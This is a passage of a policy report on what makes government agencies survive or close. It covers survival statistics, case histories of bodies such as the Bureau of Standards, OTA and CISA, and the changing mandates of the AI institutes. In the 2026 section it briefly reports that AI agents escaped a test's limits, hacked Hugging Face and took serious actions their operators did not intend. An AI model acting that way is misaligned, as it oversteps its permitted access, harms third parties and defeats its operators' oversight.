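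A statute protects an agency only partly, because a new majority can repeal it. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) argues that an agency also lasts longer when Congress limits the president's influence over it, for example by giving its head a fixed term. Its decisions then stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it.

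Agencies with a statute may also last longer partly because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that has wide support or a permanent task, and such an agency would probably have lasted longer anyway. The bill that would put the American AI institute into law might therefore protect it less than the average suggests.

The hazard of termination was also about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's founding. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power, since a divided government is more likely to include someone who will defend the agency.

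Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older an agency is, the less likely it is to die, because it gradually wins loyal supporters. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected the risk of being closed to rise before it fell, because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they know more about it. They learn mainly from rare events, such as scandals and disasters. In Lewis's data, the risk peaked about five years after an agency's founding. Agencies were also safer when the government's deficit was high, perhaps because closing one costs money at first, such as severance pay.

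### Changing the mission

Kaufman suspected that agencies survive by adapting. Organisational ecologists, who study how populations of organisations grow and shrink, doubt this. They argue that change takes a lot of resources, and that leaders rarely know enough to choose the right change and usually make it too late.

*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested both views on 142 independent US agencies (those outside the cabinet departments) between 1933 and 2011. Of these, 74 (52%) had ended. The researchers compared each agency's stated purposes in each year's *Government Manual* with those of the year before, and counted the additions and removals. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. They also recorded whether each change came before, during or after a year with a "legislative intervention",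 meaning a new law that affected the agency.

They used a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes with age. The table gives the main results. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show roughly where the true ratio is likely to be.

| Characteristic or event | Hazard ratio | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
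| Budget in the smallest quarter | 3.15 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| Sunset clause | 2.67 | 1.3 to 5.5 |
| Each step towards a weaker legal origin | 1.56 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Each purpose added | 0.43 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Each purpose removed | 1.19 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Mission change one year before a law | 7.43 | 3.2 to 17.4 |
| Mission change two years before a law | 4.06 | 1.6 to 10.2 |
| Mission change two years after a law | 0.12 | 0.01 to 1.0 |

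Legal origin has four levels: an act of Congress, a reorganisation plan, an executive order, and a departmental or military order. The result for one year before a law comes from a separate version of the model.

The results for added and removed purposes are the most direct evidence here on whether a wider or narrower mandate helps an agency survive. Neither was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. An added purpose might have cut the hazard of termination by 90% or almost doubled it, so the study doesn't show that breadth makes no difference to survival.

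Timing seemed to matter much more. An agency that changed its mission the year before a law was about 7.4 times as likely to end, while one that waited until two years after a law was about an eighth as likely. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for clear instructions from Congress and then follow them. They suggest that moving first draws political attention and makes an agency look as if it has problems. If they are right, mission creep is more dangerous to an agency than expansion by law.

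A *sunset clause* limits an agency's life in advance. Boin and colleagues counted an agency as having one if its founders gave it an end date, a fixed budget for its whole life or a specific goal to achieve. Agencies with a sunset clause have a higher risk of termination partly because the clause works as intended. For example, Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation for a limited task in 1989, and it closed in 1995.

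Sunset clauses do not always work, however. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. The 11 with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average and the others 29.8, but the clause had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other differences. The researchers speculate that critics may leave an agency alone if they expect it to expire, and that its staff have a strong reason to prove their worth before it does.

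### A worked example

Hazard ratios can be hard to interpret because they compare the risk in a single year, and the risks add up. Suppose a larger agency with a statute has a 90% chance of lasting ten years. An agency facing twice the hazard has a 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, chance, as if it had to survive the first agency's ten years twice. In general, multiplying the hazard by *k* raises the chance of survival to the power *k*.

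A small agency set up by departmental order is three steps further down the legal scale. Its hazard is therefore 3.15 × 1.56³, or about 12 times as high, and its chance of lasting ten years is

0.90^(3.15 × 1.56³) ≈ 0.28.

| Agency | Hazard compared with the first row | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, founded by statute | 1 | 90% |
| Small, founded by statute | 3.15 | 72% |
| Larger, founded by departmental order | 3.80 | 67% |
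| Small, founded by departmental order | 11.96 | 28% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast for any real agency. The 90% is an assumption, but it is reasonable because about 1.5% of the agencies in the study ended in an average year, which would give an 86% chance of lasting ten years. The calculation also assumes that every step on the legal scale has the same effect. At least two-thirds of the study's observations come from agencies founded by statute, so the study has less evidence about the weaker end of the scale. If the true ratios for both size and legal origin were at the low end of their likely ranges, the small agency's chance would be about 69%.

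### Doubts about the timing result

The effects of timing depend on very few cases. The study has 4,885 observations, each covering one agency for one year, and only about 60 involve a mission change two years after a law. At the average rate, only about one agency would have ended in those 60 observations even if the change made no difference. In the raw data, these changes are not correlated with an agency's ending, and the protection appears only after the model adjusts for other factors.

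The evidence that early change is dangerous is stronger, but the change itself may not be the cause. A change counts as early only if Congress later passes a law about the agency, and officials may not know whether it will when they make the change. The model has no separate measure of whether such a law was on the way, so the apparent danger of early change may be the danger of attracting Congress's attention. Officials in a troubled agency may also rewrite its mission because they expect Congress to act. In that case the trouble would cause both the new mission and the agency's end, and keeping the old mission would not have saved it.

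The study also relied on agencies' own entries in the *Government Manual*, which may not match what their staff do. Boin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that agencies may adapt more effectively through many small changes that their method would miss.

van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, later analysed the same 142 agencies with a different model. The results for size, sunset clauses, legal origin and timing held up, although the use of the same agencies makes this a check on the method and not new evidence. The hazard between the ages of three and nine was more than three times as high as it was before or afterwards, which fits the five-year peak that Carpenter and Lewis found.

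The newer analysis also suggests that agencies compete for money and political support. The hazard of termination began to rise once there were more than 66 independent agencies, a number the government reached in 1973. This evidence is weaker because the number of agencies in a given year is the same for all of them, so anything else that changed in Washington after 1973 could have caused the rise.

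### Units inside departments

Boin and colleagues left out offices inside larger agencies because these end much more easily. They also left out bureaus inside cabinet departments, partly because the *Government Manual* has little consistent information about them. Lewis included many bureaus inside departments but excluded research institutions and purely advisory bodies. AI institutes are often units inside a department or agency, and they mostly do research and give advice, so neither set of results covers them well. Their risk of termination is probably higher than that of an independent agency of the same size, but nobody can work out from these figures how much higher.

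The New Deal bodies inside a cabinet department lasted 20.6 years on average, and the others lasted 32.3. But bodies that answered to no larger organisation were at greater risk for roughly their first five and a half years and safer after that. Boin and colleagues found a similar reversal for bodies run by a board or commission. A parent department may protect a new unit while it is weak, and later find it easy to absorb.

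### Britain and changes of party

A British government with a parliamentary majority can change the law far more easily than an American president can. If new governments want to remove agencies their opponents created, British agencies should be especially vulnerable after a change of party. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) tested this on 723 public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, 420 of which ended.

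They found no such effect. The political distance between the founding government and the current one, which they estimated from budget speeches, had a hazard ratio of 1.00. They suggest that each party may hold back because it expects the other to retaliate, or that agencies may adjust enough to satisfy a new government. But Britain changed its governing party only once in those years, in 1997, so this was a limited test. The study also did not cover executive agencies, which deliver services under closer ministerial control. Ministers have been more willing to close these agencies when a previous minister created them.

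The American evidence on party is also less consistent than Lewis's results suggest. Among the 142 independent agencies, the hazard was less than half as high under a president from the other party, whereas Lewis found the opposite. Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83% of the New Deal bodies that ended, although Roosevelt was a Democrat. Part of the disagreement may arise because Lewis studied mostly different agencies over a different period, and because Congress often makes independent agencies harder for presidents to control. The risk to a young agency may depend less on the new president's party than on whether the president who founded it has left office. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that competition among agencies endangered them almost only after the founding president had left.

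An agency's purpose made more difference in Britain. Regulators were about half as likely to end in a given year as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty explain that a government uses an independent regulator to convince investors that it will keep its promises, and abolishing the regulator would damage that trust. Bodies that provided expertise were also less likely to end than the representative bodies (hazard ratio 0.76), but this result was only marginally significant.

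Legal form also mattered. Bodies with executive powers and departments without a minister were about half as likely as purely advisory bodies to end. This resembles the American results on size and statute, but it doesn't separate their effects, because the more durable British forms also tend to have more staff and money. Even with all this information, the model would identify which of two agencies lasted longer only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

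### When the work outlasts the agency

All these figures are about organisations, and governments often continue an organisation's work after closing it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Boin and colleagues record the Atomic Energy Commission as ending in 1974, although much of its regulatory staff continued at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2003 the British government closed the Apple and Pear Research Council and extended the remit of the Horticultural Development Council to cover apples and pears. Greasley and Hanretty therefore recorded the first council as closed and the second as surviving, although the second had taken over responsibility for the first's research.

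An agency can also survive but lose part of its remit. The Food Standards Agency did so in 2010, when there was talk of abolishing it, and a study of this kind would count it as a survivor.

Researchers also disagree about when an agency has ended. In 1949 the National Archives moved into another agency and gained a new name and new responsibilities. Lewis treated it as a new agency, while van Witteloostuijn and colleagues treated it as the same one because it kept its leader, building and staff. Such differences make termination rates hard to compare across studies.

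Closing an agency may save little if its work continues. In 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programmes would continue under other names. Carpenter and Lewis report that she cited an official study of an earlier proposal to abolish the department. The study estimated savings of only $3.5 million, from removing the secretary's office and staff.

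Moving the work to a successor can still change how well it is done. Lewis notes that an agency's position in government affects how much the president and Congress can influence it. Greasley and Hanretty add that outsiders trust a particular organisation because of its record, so a successor has to earn that trust again even if its legal duties are identical.

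## Small technical bodies that test and advise

Most statistics on agency survival leave out bodies that only do research and give advice, so individual histories are a better guide to what happens to them. The closest historical precedents for AI institutes are American bodies that employ specialists and have scientific authority but little or no power to compel anyone. Because these bodies rarely imposed rules, their critics mostly complained about a test result, a report or a piece of advice.

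Five cases are useful here. One is the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, the parent of the American AI institute. The Bureau and the cybersecurity agency described below each had thousands of staff, but only a few people did the work that got them into trouble.

### A battery additive

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 to maintain the country's units of measurement. The bureau also did research and tested products for other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which dealt with misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which dealt with mail fraud. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, testing for these regulators cost $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of the bureau's budget.

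To stay out of commercial disputes, the bureau normally tested branded products only for other agencies and did not let companies use its name in advertising. It learned the value of these rules after testing a waterproofing paint called Aquella for the paint's promoter in 1942. After one summer, its staff rated two of four painted walls "excellent". After a longer test they rated none excellent and one poor, but New York City's building board, which had seen only the first report, published it and approved the paint. The bureau's director later sent a correction to more than 20,000 people who had asked about Aquella. The Secretary of Commerce retracted the correction on behalf of would-be dealers, although nobody ever disputed the bureau's measurements.

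A battery additive called AD-X2 caused a much bigger fight. Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold it in the late 1940s as a powder that could revive worn-out car batteries. It was a mixture of magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt). The bureau had tested such additives since the early 1920s and had condemned them as a class (Martin 2025). Ritchie insisted that his was different, and he had customer testimonials and the support of a retired Berkeley chemist. The bureau's scientists tested AD-X2 repeatedly and found no effect. They also departed from their usual practice by letting the National Better Business Bureau publish a statement that named the product. In February 1953, after hearing evidence from the bureau's scientists, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to the senders marked "Fraudulent".

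President Eisenhower had taken office a month earlier. His Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, had sat on the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Weeks got the Post Office to suspend its order after three days. His assistant secretary then stopped the bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives, and in March he told its director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place".

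Weeks also made the better argument that a small company could do little to defend itself if the bureau made a mistake. The bureau was not supposed to approve or condemn products, but other agencies could use its results to stop a company's advertising and its mail. When senators questioned Astin in June, one asked whether the bureau had unintentionally become a regulator. Astin replied that it only found facts and that other agencies did the regulating. He was legally correct, but that would have been little comfort to Ritchie, whose business depended on how those agencies used the facts.

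Scientists came to Astin's defence. On the day the news broke, a former president of the American Physical Society called Enrico Fermi, who then held the post, to ask for a response. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, including some who worked on guided missiles, and the bureau's head of weapons research warned that his divisions could become useless within a year. Weeks also needed the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president refused unless Astin stayed during the review. Weeks gave in the day before the resignation was to take effect, and in August he reinstated Astin permanently.

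The academy's reviewers reported in October that the bureau's battery work was excellent and that the evidence supported its view of AD-X2. By then the Post Office had cancelled its order against Ritchie, saying that the evidence conflicted and that it could not prove he meant to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission dropped its own case against him in 1956. Martin therefore describes the scientists' success as a political and institutional victory, won without persuading the government that they were right about the additive. Several senators could not believe that so many experienced businessmen would keep buying a useless powder. The bureau's scientists suspected that the packet's instructions to clean the battery and charge it slowly had helped the customers.

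A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the whole bureau. The Korean War had turned much of it into a weapons laboratory, and NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* records that the military supplied 80% of the bureau's money in the 1952 budget year. Kelly's committee wanted to move the weapons work to the Defense Department and increase funding for basic research. In September 1953 Weeks transferred four divisions with about 2,000 people to the Army and Navy. NIST's *The Crucial Decade* reports that the bureau lost more than half of its $50 million budget, and that its staff had fallen from almost 4,600 to 2,800 by the end of 1954. It kept its work on standards, calibration and basic research. For a time it also kept testing products for other agencies, though the committee wanted the Secretary of Commerce to handle any nontechnical policy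 questions. The bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products.

The transfer was probably not a punishment for the battery tests. Astin had asked for an outside review before Weeks dismissed him, and the war had caused the imbalance that the committee wanted to correct. This is a more convincing use of the core-mission argument than the EPA's in 2025, because independent experts decided what the core was and the weapons staff carried on at the same sites under new employers. Congress was slow to provide the other half of the plan, a larger budget for basic research, so for a while the bureau was simply smaller.

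### Advice without a constituency

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members were tired of relying on the executive branch for scientific advice. The office was to give them early warning of the good and bad effects a technology might have. This was its only function, and the law forbade it to run laboratories or test facilities. But the office could study almost any subject with a technical side, including genetic engineering, climate change, telecommunications and nuclear weapons. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, counts about 750 publications over the office's lifetime. From 1985 Congress limited the office to 143 employees, so it relied heavily on outside experts.

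The founders designed the office to be neutral. Its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and of senators and representatives. Ordinary members of Congress could not ask for a study, because requests had to come through a committee's leaders or the board. The staff set out policy options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one.

The office's neutral procedures did not prevent accusations of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Three reviewers chosen by the office's director defended the office's study of the shield, although Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said the staff had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work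 and had said so.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment for several reasons, not because of any single report. Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own budget, which included $22 million a year for the office. Critics argued that other bodies did the same work, and that the office's studies, which usually took 18 months to two years, often arrived after Congress had voted. Ron Packard, the congressman in charge of the budget bill, called its staff "good, solid professionals" but said that its mission had spread "beyond science". He had a point about some subjects, such as America's role in United Nations peacekeeping, which the staff were studying when the office closed. But Congress had told the office in 1972 to examine the social and political effects of technology, so its original mandate covered most of this breadth.

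Amo Houghton, a Republican who supported the Office of Technology Assessment, wanted to save much of its work by moving it to the Congressional Research Service. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the House voted for the move and set aside $15 million. A Senate committee objected that a merger would harm the research service. An attempt to save the office itself failed in the Senate by 54 votes to 45, and negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it.

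Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, quotes an explanation from John Gibbons, who had run the office for 14 years: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The rules that protected the staff from political pressure also kept them away from most members of Congress, and many of the newcomers in 1995 hardly knew what the office did. Gibbons had reason to prefer this explanation to complaints about late reports, but it fits how the office closed. Both sides in a debate often quoted its studies, but no industry, profession or region depended on it, and few politicians would lose support for closing it.

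Congress never repealed the office's statute, which, like the EPA's noise law, is still in force but unfunded. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took up some of the work and published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140.

### Back pain

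Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 with little opposition, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003). The agency paid for research on which medical treatments worked and published 19 guidelines for doctors, on subjects such as bedsores and heart disease. It convened a new panel of outside experts for each guideline. In 1995 GAO told Congress that people praised the agency's rigorous methods but found the guidelines too broad and hard to use.

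The guideline that nearly destroyed the agency was published in December 1994 and covered acute low back pain. Four of the 23 panel members were surgeons, and the panel recommended treatment without surgery for most patients. Researchers funded by the agency had also reviewed the evidence on spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back, and found few conditions for which studies had shown it worked. The screws some surgeons used added $13,000 to the cost of each operation, according to slides from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, so surgeons and manufacturers stood to lose a lot of money.

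The North American Spine Society organised a letter-writing campaign. A surgeon on its board founded a patients' group that called for Congress to abolish the agency, and a device company, Sofamor Danek, asked a court to block the guideline. The agency had survived a similar attack in 1993, when eye surgeons objected to its research on cataracts, according to a history quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*. This time the surgeons had a new House majority that was looking for programmes to cut, and the House prepared a 1996 budget with no funding for the agency.

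Other professional societies lobbied for the agency, and the Senate rescued it. Accounts differ on the size of the budget cut. *Newtered*, by the journalist Shannon Brownlee, puts it at 21% of a $159 million budget, and the Kaiser Permanente slides put it at 25%. An agency spokeswoman later told Managed Care (1999) that "we were cut in half", which may have been a figure of speech. The cut affected research as well as guidelines, and according to the slides, the agency could not start new research projects for years.

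In the spring of 1996 the agency announced that it would write no guidelines in the next budget year. Its administrator, Clifton Gaus, said that doctors and insurers wanted the scientific evidence so that they could write their own (AHCPR, 1996). The Kaiser Permanente slides attribute the decision to intimidation. Both explanations may be right, since GAO had found real faults with the guidelines, but the surgeons' campaign probably had some influence on a decision the agency made just after its narrow escape. The agency never restarted the programme. It paid research centres to review the evidence and left others to decide what doctors should do.

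Congress reauthorised the agency in 1999 with overwhelming support and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Brownlee explains that the word "policy" in the old name had reminded people of President Clinton's failed health plan, and that the agency could no longer tell Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which treatments to cover. Although it lost this function, it still studied all of medicine. Giving up the guidelines seems to have helped the agency, because many politicians who had wanted to abolish it were now willing to support it.

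House Republicans tried to abolish AHRQ again in 2012 and 2015, and in 2017 the Trump administration proposed absorbing it into the National Institutes of Health. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that he would merge it with his department's planning office, and layoffs began within days. Kennedy presented this as part of a reorganisation of the whole department, not as a response to anything AHRQ had published. Giving up guidelines had rid the agency of one set of opponents, but it remained vulnerable to the argument used to close the technology office, that someone else could do the work.

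AHRQ also provides staff and research for the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside experts that rates screening tests and other preventive care. A 2010 law requires most private insurers to pay for services that the panel rates highly. Kennedy postponed the panel's July 2025 meeting.

### Election falsehoods

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American computer networks, power stations, pipelines and other essential systems. Congress created it in 2018 from an existing office in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA can give orders to other civilian agencies about their computers, and it inspected chemical plants until Congress let that power lapse in 2023. Otherwise it mostly offers advice, warnings and free security checks, which states and companies can refuse.

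Election systems became part of this work in January 2017, when the homeland security secretary declared them critical infrastructure. Protecting voting machines and voter lists from hackers clearly suited the agency. But its staff also passed on local officials' reports of false posts about voting to social media companies, which then decided whether to remove them. In 2020 CISA started a website to correct election rumours. Its staff could argue that a false message about where to vote can stop people from voting, just as a broken machine can. But Congress had not passed a law asking CISA to deal with falsehoods, and judging what people say requires different skills from securing a network. This was probably mission creep under the definition used earlier, though people who think the agency's purpose was to protect elections from any kind of interference would disagree.

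President Trump dismissed CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after the agency contradicted his claims of widespread election fraud. Republicans later accused CISA of helping to censor conservatives. According to ASIS International, CISA said under President Biden that it had never run censorship programmes and that it had ended its programmes on misinformation. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the government's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether the contacts were lawful.

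The second Trump administration closed CISA's election security office in 2025, as MeriTalk's *White House Eyes 29% CISA Workforce Cut* reports. The administration also planned cuts beyond this disputed task. Its budget request for 2026 would have cut nearly 1,000 full-time staff, according to Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025). The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, said that CISA had acted as a "ministry of truth" and attributed the planned cuts to ending its election work. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) found that this work accounted for 14 positions and about $40 million, with larger cuts planned elsewhere in the agency.

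| CISA division | Positions before | Positions proposed for 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated operations | 827 | 500 | 40% |
| Mission support | 788 | 570 | 28% |
| Stakeholder engagement and requirements | 200 | 53 | 74% |
| Risk management operations | 179 | 58 | 68% |
| Emergency communications | 104 | 80 | 23% |

Some of the cuts outside election work were consistent with a focus on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Dive lists 223 positions in chemical plant inspection, which had lost its legal authority, and 63 in bombing prevention and school safety, which the administration considered a job for the states. Other cuts are much harder to justify this way. eSecurity Planet's *Trump’s 2026 Budget Guts CISA* reports planned reductions of $30.8 million in checks for security weaknesses, $19.7 million in cybersecurity services for government agencies, and $14 million in a programme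 for joint defence with companies. Almost anyone would consider these activities closer to CISA's core mission than school safety.

Congress did not have to accept these proposals, but CISA still lost roughly a third of its staff through buyouts and budget cuts between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Buyouts are a poor way to narrow a mandate because employees decide whether to take them, and specialists with good offers from industry may be the first to leave.

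In April 2026 the White House proposed another cut to CISA, again saying that it would return the agency to its core work. The size of the cut is unclear. The headline figure was $707 million, but SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) describes a fall in annual funding from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, and ASIS International found that the budget's appendix showed a reduction of only about $360 million. ASIS International also notes that CISA had already shut down programmes that the proposal named as targets. Cutting those programmes would save little, so most of any real saving would have to come from elsewhere.

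In spring 2026, CISA's acting director told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs. If the earlier departures had left those jobs vacant, the agency had lost people it needed for its main work. Former officials and people in the industry worried that it could not respond well to attackers who use advanced AI models.

### Investigating without regulating

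The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has avoided most of these problems for more than half a century. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its staff of about 400 determine the probable cause of each accident and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The board can demand evidence, but it cannot write a safety rule, fine a company or ground a plane.

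When the National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967, it belonged to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in a 1974 law because its investigators often had to judge whether the department's own regulators had contributed to an accident. The president appoints its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

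The ValuJet crash of 1996 shows the benefits and limits of this design. After a fire in the cargo hold of another airliner in 1988, the board recommended fire detectors and extinguishers for holds of that type. The FAA refused to require them, and the board had no power to make it do so. Eight years later a fire in such a hold brought down the ValuJet plane. The board named the FAA's refusal as one of the causes, and a body inside the FAA would have found it difficult to do that. The FAA required the equipment in 1998.

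Congress also made it less risky for companies to cooperate. Airlines, manufacturers and unions can help the board collect facts after an accident, though they do not take part in its analysis, and nobody may use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A company criticized in a report therefore has less reason to attack the investigators than Ritchie had to attack the Bureau of Standards. However, a company that helps collect facts while under investigation is well placed to influence which facts the board sees.

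The National Transportation Safety Board's mandate has grown mainly through legislation. In 1996 Congress gave it the job of coordinating help for the families of air crash victims. Relatives have since become some of the most effective campaigners for its recommendations. After a crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in 2009, the victims' families persuaded Congress to require more experience and better training for airline pilots.

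The board is exposed to politics. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. But neither the dismissal nor the lawsuit involved an attempt to abolish the board or take away its work.

### The five side by side

| Body | Subjects | Functions | Legal footing | Organised supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards | Very broad: measurement in all of science and industry | Broad: standards, research, testing and, until 1953, weapons development | Statute; president could dismiss the director | Strong: scientific societies and its own staff |
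| OTA | Very broad: almost any technology | Narrow: advice only | Statute, still in force without funding | Weak: some members of Congress |
| AHCPR, later AHRQ | Broad: all of medical care | Research, and guidelines until 1996 | Statute, rewritten in 1999 | Moderate: researchers and professional societies |
| CISA | Broad: cyber and physical threats to many industries | Broad: advice, security checks, coordination and a few binding powers | Statute; president can dismiss the director | Moderate: security companies and former officials |
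| NTSB | Moderate: accidents in every kind of transport | Narrow: investigation and recommendations, plus help for families | Statute; members have fixed terms | Strong: victims' families, pilots and safety groups |

The number of subjects a body covered does not explain whether it survived. The Bureau of Standards and the technology office both covered nearly every technical subject, but only the technology office closed. It also had the narrowest function of these bodies, so a narrow function did not guarantee survival either.

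Functions matter more for explaining how the conflicts began. The Bureau of Standards, AHCPR and CISA got into trouble over a verdict on a product, a guideline for surgeons, and reports to social media companies about their users' posts, respectively. All of this work was close to telling people what to do. It was a small part of what each body did, but the losses spread well beyond it. The NTSB also tells people what to do, and has made thousands of recommendations. It seems to avoid similar conflicts partly because its recommendations follow accidents that the public wants to keep from happening again, and because a regulator takes the blame for any rule that results.

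Supporters could not always prevent an attack, but they influenced how it ended. All four damaging attacks succeeded only after a change of party in the White House or Congress. Ritchie, for example, had been arguing with the Bureau of Standards since 1948 and made little progress until 1953. The bureau's defenders then won because the new administration could not easily replace the missile engineers who threatened to leave, and could not get a credible review without the National Academy of Sciences. The technology office's admirers had no similar leverage and could only say that its reports were good.

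## How the British and American AI institutes' mandates have changed

Congress wrote a statute for each of the five technical bodies described above. No legislature has done the same for the British or American AI institute, so ministers and presidents have been able to change the institutes' remits with a speech, a letter or a press release. The new wording has not always matched their work, budgets and staff.

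### Britain drops bias and adds crime

When Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI. The first test results the institute published, in May 2024, covered only chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, models' ability to act on their own, and how easily users could get around safeguards.

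Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at a conference in Munich on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons' science committee. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

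In a statement to Parliament that day, Kyle gave a slightly different account, saying that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). His claim is wrong about the institute's original mandate, which included bias, but it is a fairer description of its early test results. The renaming therefore narrowed the official wording more than it narrowed the work.

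Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new methods of reducing discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, meaning checks that an AI system is fit for use. He did not say that either would test frontier models for bias before release. The government expects organisations that use AI to answer for discriminatory results, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in evidence published by UK Parliament that this includes government departments. An employer that uses a biased model may therefore be responsible for bias it did not create.

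Kyle also added to the institute's work by setting up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing, and by telling the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He kept the risk of humans losing control of AI in its mandate, writing that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

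These details help to settle whether the renaming widened or narrowed the mandate. The renaming moved the emphasis from social harms to crime and left most of the research programme in place. OECD's entry called the new mandate broader, but safety and security had both been part of the institute's work from the start. Critics were right that bias had gone, but several other social questions remained. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject related to free speech.

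Some critics worried more about how the institute would work than about which subjects it covered. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, warned in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that superficial checks in the name of security could give AI systems approval before they were ready. The group wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry, which Kyle's statement described as the basis of the British institute's work.

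### New tasks in 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on September 7 about a series of incidents in which agents had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had each reported some of them. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or more than fivefold growth a year. The newest models were ahead of that trend.

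The government then gave AISI work beyond testing and research. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on October 12 that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British computer networks, were examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers also planned to look at ways to report near misses, but did not say that AISI would run a reporting system.

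Standards also became a larger part of AISI's job. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and to companies that wanted an independent evaluation of their models (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

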